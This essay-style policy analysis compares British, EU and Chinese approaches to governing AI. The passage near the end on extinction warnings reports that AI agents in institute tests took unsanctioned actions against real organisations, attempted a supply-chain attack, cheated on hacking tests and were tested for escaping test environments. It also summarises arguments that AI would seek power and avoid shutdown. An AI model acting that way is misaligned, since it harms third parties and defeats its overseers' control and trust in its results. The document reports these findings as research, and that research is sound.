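The government accepted a claim about human survival and responded with the ordinary measures of a budget, a team of scientists and a series of meetings. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, but point out that it still has no legal power to make companies share their models and that its access has been under threat. Companies' goodwill has so far given the institute valuable access. According to Cavanaugh and Singer (2026), in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, it was the only body outside the United States to which Anthropic gave early access to its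 Mythos models. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute's position as delicate now that calls for regulation are growing.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Delegates at Bletchley agreed to keep meeting. "Safety" was in the title of the first summit only.

| Summit | Declaration | Main concern | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley, November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Catastrophic harm from frontier models | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China |
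| AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 | Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI | Safety, with innovation and inclusion as equal aims | Ten countries and the EU, including the United States but not China |
| AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | Unequal access, concentrated markets, work and energy use | About 60 countries, including China but not the United States or Britain |
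| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit declaration | Spreading access to AI and its benefits | More than 80 countries, including the United States, China and Britain |

The most specific promises came from the Seoul summit. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and other developers, including the Chinese company Zhipu AI, promised to write and follow frameworks for keeping the risks of their frontier models tolerable. Meta's leaders had not signed the extinction statement, but the company found a promise about managing risk easier to accept.

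Safety was one of several themes in Paris. The French hosts also wanted to attract investment, and Vice President Vance told delegates that he had not come to talk about AI safety. The British government gave a different reason for not signing, saying that the text lacked practical detail on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) treats the refusal as part of a "sharp turn" away from safety and towards American priorities. Both readings could be true, because the complaint about security also gave Britain a convenient reason to side with Washington.

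By the New Delhi summit, governments saw the problem mainly as too few people having AI, nearly the reverse of the problem at Bletchley. The hosts' interests explain much of this change. India has over a billion people who could use AI and no company at the frontier, so its government cared more about access than restraint. The list of signatories also grew as the declarations required less, and the New Delhi text relies on voluntary initiatives.

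Technical work on safety continued outside the declarations. More than 100 experts, chaired by Bengio, produce the International AI Safety Report, which began at Bletchley. Government institutes still test models together, though their group, which started in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

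### From safety to security

Three days after the Paris summit, on 14 February 2025, Kyle told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute (both abbreviated AISI). The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a new team to work with the Home Office on criminal misuse, and closer ties with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre. In the same document, officials said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech", and Kyle said its work "won't change".

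| Risk | Founding remit, 2023 | Renaming, 2025 | Published work, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | Included | Kept and put first | About a dozen posts on hacking, others on biological models |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Not named | Added | A method for measuring how AI helps with fraud |
| Loss of human control | Included | Kept, but missing from the first announcement | Tests for sabotage, cheating and escape from test environments |
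| Manipulation and persuasion | Included | Not mentioned | Studies of flattery by chatbots and of whether they admit to being AI |
| Bias and discrimination | Included | Dropped | None |
| Freedom of speech | Not named | Ruled out | None |

In a written statement to Parliament ten days later, Kyle (2025) said that the new name better reflected "the priorities that they have always focused on". The founding paper contradicts him on bias. In it, DSIT made societal impacts, including biased outputs and systemic discrimination, one of four areas for early testing. Sunak had also promised work on everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks, as The Independent recalled.

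Kyle seems, however, to have removed a stated duty that the institute had mostly stopped carrying out. In February 2024 its early findings included racial bias in an image generator, but by May its tests of leading models covered hacking, chemistry, biology, the models' ability to act on their own and the strength of their safeguards. None of the roughly 40 items that AISI posted on its blog between February and October 2026 has bias or discrimination in its title or summary, and neither does any post from the year before the renaming.

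That still has consequences, because outsiders can hold an institution to a stated duty. In a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science and technology committee, Kyle (2025) said that other parts of his department dealt with bias, for example through a competition called the Fairness Innovation Challenge. He did not suggest that any of them would test frontier models before release, which is the institute's particular advantage.

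Stone's causal stories help explain which risks stayed in the institute's remit. Hacking, fraud and the making of abuse images all have a culprit who means to do harm, whereas bias, which was dropped, is usually inadvertent. Of Harris's examples, the woman with the abusive partner would arguably fit the new institute better than the pensioner with the faulty algorithm, because the partner is committing a crime. Loss of control is the exception, since nobody need intend it. The February announcement covered only people who misuse AI, but in both the letter and the statement to Parliament, Kyle wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" and that Britain could not ignore them.

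The reaction was mostly about the name. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, reported the change together with an agreement, announced the same day, for the government to explore using Anthropic's AI in public services. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that those alarmed included Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. AI Now, an American research institute, saw the defence partnership as a sign that Britain was turning to frontier AI for its armed forces and security services. It warned that flaws in the models would themselves endanger national security.

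Ministers were probably thinking of the American government. President Trump had taken office less than a month before, and his allies regarded work on bias and misinformation as a cover for censorship. That would explain why officials ruled out work on freedom of speech, which nobody had asked the institute to study. Four months later, the American government removed "safety" from its own institute's name. However, no public document shows that Kyle acted to please the Americans, and the institute needed little persuasion to call itself a security body because it already spent most of its time on weapons and hacking.

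In 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) studies more than security. Its six priorities include human influence and "societal resilience", meaning how society copes as AI spreads through the economy. Its researchers have also measured how much AI raises productivity in common office tasks, which is hard to describe as a security question. Ministers have moved further towards the language of defence than the institute's scientists have. In October 2026 the government announced a set of measures in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), issued jointly with the institute and the National Cyber Security Centre.

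### Who gains from extinction warnings

Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, asked AI developers why they keep building the technology if it might end humanity. Cheung (2024) takes up her question in *Regulating Generative AI Threats and Social Commons in the Public Interest*. Many critics answer that the warnings are good for business, because investors are attracted to a product powerful enough to destroy the world. Disconnect, a blog critical of the technology industry, accuses Sam Altman of OpenAI and other executives of choosing which danger to warn about in order to head off other people's complaints.

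A warning can also lead to rules that suit large firms. Two weeks before the extinction statement, Altman told the US Senate that government should license the most capable models. That autumn, Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's main AI research group, said big companies were using the fear of extinction to get rules that would crush open-source competitors. Oxford Political Review's *Private Sector Firms Are Telling the Stories* (2025) argues that a deeper cause is the outsourcing of government technology since the 1980s. Officials who no longer understand a technology depend on companies to explain it, and may end up with regulation that serves those companies (regulatory capture).

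Britain fits this account in some respects. The prime minister listened to chief executives in May 2023 and then held the summit they suggested. Their companies got a respected government tester with no power to stop a release. But they did not get licences to keep competitors out, and the institute was an attempt to rebuild expertise the government had lost. The large companies also disagreed with each other. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, ridiculed the idea that AI would take over the world. Meta gave its models away, so it had a commercial reason to play down the danger, just as its rivals may have had one to play it up.

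Defenders first reply that many of the people giving the warning had little to gain from it commercially. Hinton left Google to speak freely, and said he partly regretted his life's work. Bengio and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, are university professors. Commercial motives cannot explain why they signed, although academics can also gain attention and research money from a danger in their own field.

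The idea is also older than the AI industry. Wang, who is critical of the focus on extinction, traces it to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that "the dominance of the machine" was coming nearer. Alan Turing had said much the same in 1951. Stephen Hawking and Nick Bostrom repeated the warning in 2014, before OpenAI existed. This is good evidence that companies did not invent the fear, though they may still have used it.

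Wang's own objection is to the values of the people who made AI safety a field of research. In Wang's account, they share an outlook, rooted in cybernetics and transhumanism, in which technology leads either to utopia or to extinction. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres make a harsher version of the argument in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), tracing the ambition to build artificial general intelligence to a group of ideologies with links to eugenics. But hardly anyone needs an unusual philosophy to oppose human extinction, and the signatories are too varied to represent one movement. Values matter more in setting priorities. A government has to weigh the probability of a catastrophe and the number of people at stake before putting that risk ahead of the harm an algorithm is doing to a benefit claimant today, and Gebru and Torres would weigh both differently from Bostrom.

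Gebru and Torres also think that general intelligence is a mistaken goal. Engineers can test a bridge or a translation program because they know what it is for, but nobody can specify what a system that does everything should do, so nobody can show that it is safe. LeCun rejects the term "general intelligence" because he thinks human intelligence is itself specialised and there is no general kind for a machine to reach. Neither argument removes the danger, since the first is a reason to worry about such systems, and a machine could be better than people at hacking or biology without being general in LeCun's sense.

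*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a philosophical paper, questions the reasoning behind the warnings. The usual argument is that money, computing power and not being switched off are useful for almost any goal, so a capable AI system would seek them whatever its makers wanted, and might disempower humanity in the process. The paper challenges recent versions of this argument and concludes that governments have shown more concern than the case for it supports, citing Sunak's summit as one example. The demand for better arguments is fair, but a government does not need proof before it pays for tests, and the institute's tests now provide a kind of evidence that philosophers did not have in 2023.

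Some of that evidence is uncomfortable for the institute, which disclosed in 2026 that AI agents in a routine hacking test had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". In October it published an investigation into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 model had attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on. Its researchers found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra acted similarly in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models, and that models cheated in all of the institute's tests of hacking ability. In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that models from both companies could complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network much faster than a skilled person, who would need about 20 hours.

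These results make loss of control harder to dismiss as science fiction or marketing. An agent that attacks real organisations without permission has exceeded its instructions, whatever one thinks of general intelligence. The results still fall well short of extinction, and cheating on a test may be just the easiest route to a high score, not evidence of power-seeking. They also came from a body that exists because of the extinction warnings. Critics may suspect it of finding what it was set up to find, but they would have to explain why it chose to publicise a failure of its own safeguards.

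## The EU AI Act: fundamental rights, product safety and competitiveness

The European Union has passed a law to regulate AI, whereas Britain's AI institute depends on the goodwill of the companies it tests. The AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024 and applies to any company, wherever it is based, that sells AI systems in the Union's 27 member states. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, had promised to protect people's rights, but it drafted the Act as a product safety law, like those for toys and lifts. Since 2024 European leaders have increasingly treated the Act as a cost to business, and in 2026 they postponed its rules for high-risk AI.

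### From rights to product safety

In 2019 experts appointed by the Commission published voluntary guidelines for "trustworthy AI", based on fundamental rights such as dignity, privacy and equal treatment. Smuha points out in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* that regulators elsewhere mostly issued only such voluntary guidance, whereas the Union chose binding rules.

The European Union can legislate only where its treaties allow, and they give it no general power to protect fundamental rights against private companies. But Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets it replace differing national laws with common ones so that goods and services can cross borders freely. If Germany required tests of hiring software and Italy did not, for example, a developer would face different rules in each country. The AI Act, officially *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024),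 is therefore based on Article 114. It is also based on Article 16, which covers personal data and supports some of the Act's limits on police use of AI.

The EU has harmonised product rules in much the same way since 1985. Legislators set general requirements, private standards bodies work out the technical details, and manufacturers check their products and add the CE mark found on toys and kettles. The Commission's April 2021 proposal applied this method to AI, which turned rights into properties a product should have. The right to non-discrimination, for example, became a duty to examine training data for bias.

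This helps because developers have to look for problems before anyone is harmed, and they know their software better than a rejected applicant or a judge does. But the method suits some harms better than others. Engineers can agree on how much weight a lift cable must hold, but a technical standard cannot settle how large a gap between men's and women's selection rates is acceptable, because in discrimination law that depends partly on whether the employer has a good reason for the gap.

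Supporting business was part of the Act's purpose from the start. Article 1 lists the internal market and the "uptake" of trustworthy AI before the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights, as shown in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. In 2021 the Commission saw little conflict between these aims, since it expected people to buy products they trusted. The Commission still says on its page about the law, *AI Act*, that the Act puts Europe in a position to lead globally.

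### Four levels of risk

| Level | Examples | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Social scoring, software that infers employees' emotions, databases of faces scraped from the internet | A ban, with some exceptions |
| High | Hiring, exam marking, credit scoring, AI that controls the safety of a lift | Requirements before sale and during use |
| Limited | Chatbots, deepfakes | People must be told that they are dealing with AI |
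| Minimal | Spam filters, video games | Almost no duties |

The Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Its approach is close to what Corry calls riskification, because companies manage the danger through tests, records and precautions for as long as the product is in use.

An AI system can be high-risk under the Act if it is a safety component of a product that already needs an outside inspection, such as a lift or a medical device. It can also be high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including employment, education, policing and migration. The Commission can add uses within those areas if they are as dangerous as the ones already listed. It cannot add a ninth area without new legislation, so a serious harm in an area that legislators did not foresee in 2024 could remain outside the high-risk rules for years.

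### Hiring software under the Act

Suppose that a company develops software that compares CVs with a vacancy and ranks the applicants. The high-risk rules will apply to such software from December 2027, in roughly this order:

1. The developer works out whether the software is high-risk. The European Commission's *Employment*, a page of worked examples, puts ranking tools in this category even if recruiters can override them, because the scores strongly influence the decision. Software that only schedules interviews or files CVs in a searchable database is exempt.
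2. The developer sets up a system for managing risks, examines the training data for bias, keeps technical records and makes it possible for people to oversee the software.
3. The developer carries out a conformity assessment, which means showing that the product meets the requirements. It can do this itself. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, notes that among the uses in Annex III only biometric systems, such as facial recognition, currently involve outside assessors. The developer then adds the CE mark and registers the software in an EU database.
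4. The employer tells job applicants and workers' representatives about the software, puts a trained person in charge of overseeing it and keeps its logs for at least six months. Most private employers do not have to assess its effect on fundamental rights. That duty falls on public bodies, companies that provide public services, and some lenders and insurers.

Technical standards matter most in the second and third steps. If a developer follows a standard that the EU has officially recognised, regulators presume that its product meets the matching requirements. The Commission asked two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write these standards. Their committees, which include many company experts, therefore have to decide what counts as a sufficient check for bias, even though legislators passed the law to protect a right.

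If the software gives a qualified woman a low score and the employer rejects her, then under the European Commission's *Article 86* she can ask the employer for a "clear and meaningful" explanation of the software's role and the main elements of the decision. She can also complain to the national authority that supervises the market. Organisations can complain too, according to *EU AI Act Decoded*, a guide by the law firm Steptoe. But under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85*, the authority only has to take complaints "into account" in its work. The Act does not entitle her to compensation or to another chance at the job.

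People harmed by an AI system have to rely on other laws for remedies the AI Act does not provide. The reason given in Recital 170, part of the Act's preamble, is that existing European and national laws "already provide effective remedies". But in 2022 the European Commission had proposed an AI liability directive that would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and in some cases presume that a fault had caused the harm. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. New product liability rules that take effect on 9 December 2026 cover software, but people can claim compensation under them only for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for discrimination.

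The woman could sue the employer for sex discrimination. If she can produce facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that there was none. Those facts are hard to find, because one rejection reveals little about how the software treats women in general. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant had no right to learn whether the employer had hired somebody else. The right to an explanation improves on that. The consumer organisation BEUC, which says it successfully called for the right, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must be good enough for people to challenge a decision. In an article, the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc predicts that the right will have a limited effect, partly because data protection law already contains a similar one. An explanation of one decision also need not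 include the figures she would want most, the scores of all the other applicants by sex.

The AI Act's high-risk rules may not protect a job applicant if the hiring software is old. Developers who put a system on the market before the rules apply can keep selling it without complying, as long as they do not significantly change its design. Hiring software changes often, so this exemption may not last long, but it gives developers a reason to sell early and to describe later changes as minor.

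### How general-purpose models entered the law

The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by their intended purpose. A language model that can write poems, computer code and job references has no single purpose, so it fitted none of the categories. National governments noticed the gap later that year. In 2022, OpenAI told EU officials that its GPT-3 model was not high-risk in itself. That position would have left most duties with the companies that used the model for high-risk purposes.

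After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, it was much harder to leave the models themselves out of the Act. The European Parliament proposed duties for their developers in June 2023. In November, France, Germany and Italy objected that binding rules would hold back European developers such as Mistral, and proposed codes of conduct instead. Parliament and the member states agreed on two sets of duties in December. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, publish a summary of its training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

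The Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant effect on the Union's market and can spread widely through the products built on those models. The effect may come from the models' reach or from harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Commission presumes that a model has such capabilities if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold.

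In 2023 only GPT-4 and perhaps one or two other models were above the threshold. Its advantage is that developers can calculate how much computing a model's training will use before they finish the model, while dangerous abilities may take months to discover. But the amount of computing used in training doesn't directly measure how dangerous a model is. Engineers learn to build more capable models with the same amount of computing, and a trained model can become more capable by spending longer on each answer.

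Several groups got part of their definition of the problem into these rules. Publishers and artists wanted protection for their work. Smaller European companies wanted information about the models they built on, so that they would not be responsible for faults they could not see. The special category for the most powerful models, identified by computing power, came largely from researchers worried about catastrophe, who had been making the same case in Britain. Their influence is clearest in the code of practice of July 2025, which independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, drafted to help developers comply. Developers who follow it must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The legal definition of systemic risk includes fundamental rights, but the code lists them among the things developers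 should consider when looking for further risks. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

### Military and national security exemptions

The Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a government or a private company. One justification is that EU treaties make national security the responsibility of each member state. Another, given in the Act's Recital 24 (reproduced by Mishcon de Reya), is that international law is a more suitable framework for military AI. This second justification is less reassuring because the talks in Geneva have not produced binding limits on autonomous weapons.

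The exemption for defence and national security depends on how a system is used, not on what its developer intended. Under the Act's preamble, as reproduced by the German data protection firm DATUREX, even a system sold for civilian use falls outside the Act when it is used for either purpose. An intelligence agency could therefore use commercial software to rank people as possible threats without meeting any of the requirements an employer would face when ranking job applicants.

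The Act covers police forces, but with many exceptions. They may use live facial recognition in public places only to find missing persons or victims of certain crimes, to prevent an attack or an immediate threat to life, or to find a suspect in a serious crime. A judge or independent authority has to approve each use, although in an emergency the police can start first and apply within 24 hours.

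The line between policing and national security is therefore important but unclear. Vogiatzoglou, in *The AI Act National Security Exception* on the legal blog Verfassungsblog, explains that the exemption took its final form late in the negotiations and may be narrower than it looks. The Court of Justice has held that EU law still applies when a government makes private companies carry out security measures for it. If a government ordered telephone companies to search their customers' records with AI, it might not escape scrutiny by calling the search a national security measure.

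### Mügge on security in market regulation

Scholars had noticed that the Union, which has no army of its own, increasingly pursued security by regulating companies. In *The securitization of the EU's digital tech regulation*, Mügge (2023) argued that security aims also enter rules that officials had written for commercial reasons. This can happen because a technology is useful to soldiers and police, or because society depends on it and an enemy could disrupt it. Mügge uses "securitisation" more loosely than the Copenhagen School does, for any case where officials put security ahead of considerations such as privacy or trade.

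The Commission had presented its policy as "human-centric", in contrast to corporate freedom in the United States and state surveillance in China. Many Americans described AI as a contest with China and wanted Europe to join their side. Mügge considered the struggle between these views undecided. If Europeans accepted the idea of a contest with China, he expected them to align their rules with American ones and share technology less freely with others. Military strength would matter more and the size of the European market less, and NATO might gain influence over questions the Commission used to decide. Mügge thought the Commission had left military AI out of its proposal "to no avail", because the same technology has civilian and military uses.

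*Injecting Security* (2023), a report by the Washington think tank CEPA, is an example of the argument Mügge had in mind. It criticised the United States for offering no effective opposition to "potentially threatening European regulations" and called technology "central to our joint security". In this view, a disagreement about rules for companies weakens an alliance against Russia and China.

Some of what Mügge described has happened. Legislators extended the exemption for military AI to cover national security and kept exceptions for the police. Chander and Gürses (2024), in *From Infrastructural Power to Redistribution*, see a broader trend of EU digital projects serving armed forces and law enforcement. *How EU industrial policy got its groove back* (2026) covers four policies, including support for chip factories and for supplies of critical raw materials. It finds that the Commission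 won over sceptical businesses by presenting intervention as a way to protect the single market, but that limited funding and disagreements between member states held the policies back.

The transatlantic alliance on AI rules did not come about. The council in which American and European officials coordinated technology policy last met in April 2024, and the Trump administration has since attacked European digital laws. European leaders now talk more about depending too much on American companies. Since December 2024, the commissioner responsible for the AI Act has been executive vice-president for "tech sovereignty, security and democracy". Security did become more important in European technology policy, but partly as a reason to keep a distance from the United States. Security has affected what the Union funds and exempts more than it has affected the rules for hiring software, which changed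 for a different reason.

### The Draghi report and the Digital Omnibus

In September 2024, a month after the Act came into force, Mario Draghi published *The Future of European Competitiveness*. The Commission had asked Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and president of the European Central Bank, to write the report. He defined the problem as Europe falling behind the United States and China in productivity and advanced technology. His remedies included up to €800 billion of extra investment a year, cheaper energy and a more unified market. He also blamed regulation, counting about 100 EU laws on technology and more than 270 regulators of digital networks.

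The high-risk rules cannot have caused much of the gap, because they had not yet applied to anyone. Companies may have invested less because they expected the rules, but scarce capital and 27 separate national markets had held back European technology firms long before the Act was drafted. However, regulation was the problem in Draghi's diagnosis that the Commission could address without asking member states for money. In September 2025, Draghi called for a pause in the high-risk rules until their drawbacks were clearer.

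On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a set of changes to several digital laws, with the AI Act amendments in a separate bill. The Commission wanted the high-risk rules to start once standards and guidance were ready, or at a final deadline if they were not. Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates. Disagreement about the rules for AI in regulated products delayed a deal expected in April 2026 (Mondaq, *Digital Omnibus on AI*). Parliament approved the text on 16 June and the member states on 29 June. The amendments came into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules were due to apply.

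| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | The original bans |
| August 2025 | Duties for developers of new general-purpose models |
| August 2026 | Most other rules, and enforcement, including fines for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent or child abuse material, and marking of content by generators already on sale before August |
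| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring (previously August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products (previously August 2027) |

Legislators also made substantive changes. Employers no longer have to ensure that staff who use AI understand it well enough, only to take measures to support their understanding. Concessions for small companies now also cover somewhat larger ones. AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger somebody. Machinery makers will follow their own sector's law, and the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to that law by August 2028.

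Other changes strengthened the law. The new bans followed an outcry in January 2026 over Grok, xAI's chatbot, which users had prompted to undress women and children in photographs. The bans cover tools made for this purpose and tools whose developers could foresee such images but failed to take reasonable precautions. Legislators justified the bans as protecting dignity and private life, so appeals to rights still had influence when the victims were easy to identify. They also allowed more companies to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. This may help people who suffer discrimination, though with some loss of privacy.

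The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) presents the changes as support for companies that keeps the law's main provisions. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because Brussels has mainly bought itself time. That is a fair description for developers, who will eventually face most of the same requirements, but the 16-month delay matters to a job applicant whom hiring software rejects in 2027. Even the right to an explanation, which legislators did not directly postpone, will probably be of little use until the delay ends, because it depends on the postponed definition of a high-risk system.

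### Late standards, lobbying, American pressure or framing

The official reason for the delay was that standards and national authorities were not ready, and the record supports this. The European Parliament research service's timeline, *AI Act* (2025), shows that CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first of the standards, on quality management, in October 2026, two months after the high-risk rules were originally due to start. Companies could legally have complied without standards, but they would have had to guess what regulators would accept. Some delay was therefore likely however the problem was described. But late standards do not explain why legislators also narrowed the definition of a safety component or relaxed the duty to train staff.

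Lobbying explains more of these changes. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. A Commission spokesman said there would be no pause, but four months later the Commission proposed one for the high-risk rules. The change for machinery also looks like a concession to industry. The title of the Commission's bill, quoted in the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), did not mention the machinery law, which legislators added during the negotiations. But companies did not get everything. The Commission had wanted to drop the registration requirement for systems whose developers decide they are not high-risk after all, but legislators kept a simpler version of it.

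American pressure explains the result less well. In Paris in February 2025, Vice President Vance attacked heavy regulation of AI. American diplomats objected to the draft code of practice that spring, and in August President Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. If this pressure had been decisive, developers of general-purpose models, most of which are American, should have received the most relief. But their duties stayed in place, and the power to fine them took effect on schedule in August 2026. Legislators also gave the Commission's AI Office more power over products that these companies build on their own models. American pressure may still have made European leaders more willing to delay the other rules.

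The competitiveness frame helps to explain why late AI standards became an occasion to cut obligations. The Commission's first "omnibus", in February 2025, reduced companies' duties to report on sustainability, and similar bills for farming, defence and chemicals followed. None of these had anything to do with AI standards. However, the 2024 elections had moved Parliament to the right, and many of its new members would have wanted fewer rules whatever Draghi had written. Draghi had also consulted many companies, so his report partly reflected what business already wanted. But because he was respected and argued for a purpose beyond profit, politicians who had voted for the Act found it easier to vote to change it.

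## China: falling behind, social stability and AI safety

European leaders turned against parts of the AI Act when they began to worry about falling behind. Chinese leaders have worried about this since they first made AI a national priority, and they also fear that AI could weaken the Communist Party's control over what people read and say. Since 2017 they have tried to address both problems, but measures that help with one often worsen the other.

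In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. Officials described AI as "a new focus of international competition", in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), and admitted that China lagged in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. They wanted China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020 and to be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. They also expected AI to help maintain social stability, partly by detecting changes in the public mood early. In a short passage on risks, they covered jobs, privacy and international relations, and called for AI that is "safe, reliable, and controllable".

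### Security language as a call to work

Jinghan Zeng (2021) argues in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* that the central government was securitising AI to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the general public. In Zeng's account, old anxieties about technological backwardness and the security of the regime helped the language of security to spread. Backwardness is a sensitive subject in China, where schools teach that better-armed foreign powers humiliated the country in the nineteenth century. Rivalry with the United States made both anxieties more pressing.

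This differs from the Copenhagen School's model, in which a minister warns of a threat so that parliament will consent to steps it would otherwise refuse. China's leaders can fund a laboratory or fine a company without such consent. They need effort from people such as a mayor who has to find land for an AI park or an engineer who could work in California instead. The measures that followed the plan were mostly subsidies, research parks and investment funds, which are ordinary tools of Chinese industrial policy. Much of this was therefore not securitisation by Buzan and colleagues' definition. It is closer to Balzacq's version, in which security language is a strategy of persuasion.

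Local governments may also have been easy to persuade. Bartley (2025), in *China's AI Development Trajectory*, says they competed for new industries and cared more about AI's economic potential than about Beijing's security aims. Forsyth, in *Book Review*, reports that Zeng's later book puts economic priorities ahead of security as the main force behind Chinese AI policy. Security language probably gave local officials a patriotic reason for projects they already wanted. Since 2022, the central government has become less tolerant of this and has begun to coordinate AI projects more tightly. In July 2025, President Xi Jinping criticised local governments for "reckless investment" in strategic industries.

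### Control and growth

*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, finds that Chinese policy moves in a cycle. Leaders loosen the rules to encourage growth when they think China is technologically weak, and tighten control when they feel strong.

| Period | Leaders' view of Chinese AI | Economy | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
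| 2017 to early 2020 | Behind but catching up | Growth of about 6.5% a year | Heavy investment, few rules |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Strong, above all in facial recognition | Growth of 8.4% in 2021 | Rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, large fines for technology companies |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind again after ChatGPT | Growth of 3.1% in 2022, high youth unemployment | Softer rules for generative AI |
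| From early 2025 | Strong again after DeepSeek | Weak | Labelling rules, and a campaign to spread AI through the economy |

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which began as an internet censor, wrote the rules of the second period. Its officials worried that apps that chose news for each user would push aside the stories the party wanted everyone to see. From March 2022 they required companies to register such algorithms and let users turn off personalized recommendations. They also told companies to spread "positive energy", a requirement too vague to enforce. Rules on deepfakes followed in January 2023. Regulators learned from this work what they could usefully ask of AI companies, and they later adapted the algorithm register for chatbots.

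Singer and Sheehan's account explains the timing of these rules better than authoritarian government does, because the same party was in power throughout. But the account rests on only four periods, and they fit the cycle loosely. Singer and Sheehan call 2025 the first time since 2017 that technological confidence and the economy moved in opposite directions, yet in 2017 officials thought China was behind while the economy was growing quickly.

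### ChatGPT and the 2023 measures

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Zeng (2025), in *ChatGPT as a security threat*, finds that its success made Chinese officials fear both losing ground to the United States and a threat to the party's ideology. A chatbot trained mostly on foreign text could give Chinese users information that censors had spent years removing. The government responded by regulating generative AI while pushing Chinese companies to build their own. When one of them, DeepSeek, succeeded, Washington became anxious too. Zeng explains this pattern as a security dilemma.

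In April 2023 the CAC published draft rules that put control first. Developers would have had to guarantee that all their training data and everything their models produced was true and accurate, which no developer can do. Chinese scholars held meetings and published suggested changes, and companies including Baidu lobbied quietly. The final version, which the CAC and six other regulators issued on 10 July according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023), was much milder. The National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the economy, signed second, and in China the order of signatures on a regulation indicates influence. The first article lists the "healthy development" of generative AI as a purpose alongside national security and the public interest, as translated in Digital Policy Alert's *China*.

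The Interim Measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China, so a company that uses a model only internally is outside them. Public services have two main duties:

- Content: what a model produces must respect "socialist core values" and must not damage social stability. Providers also have to protect privacy and prevent discrimination.
- Assessment and filing: a provider whose service could influence public opinion must have it assessed and file it with the authorities. Companies filed 64 generative AI services in 2023 and 238 in 2024.

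A 2024 technical document explains how to do the assessment. Developers need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions on a forbidden list, but no more than 5% of a set it ought to answer. The test serves growth as well as control, because the 5% limit prevents an overcautious company from selling a chatbot that avoids every question about China.

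Interests explain the softening between April and July well. Officials still feared losing ideological control, but they had to weigh that fear against a weak economy and companies that said they could not comply. Framing helped the people who argued for the softening, because they could present growth as a form of security. The legal scholar Zhang Linghan did so by using a phrase common in party circles, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security," in the title of an analysis.

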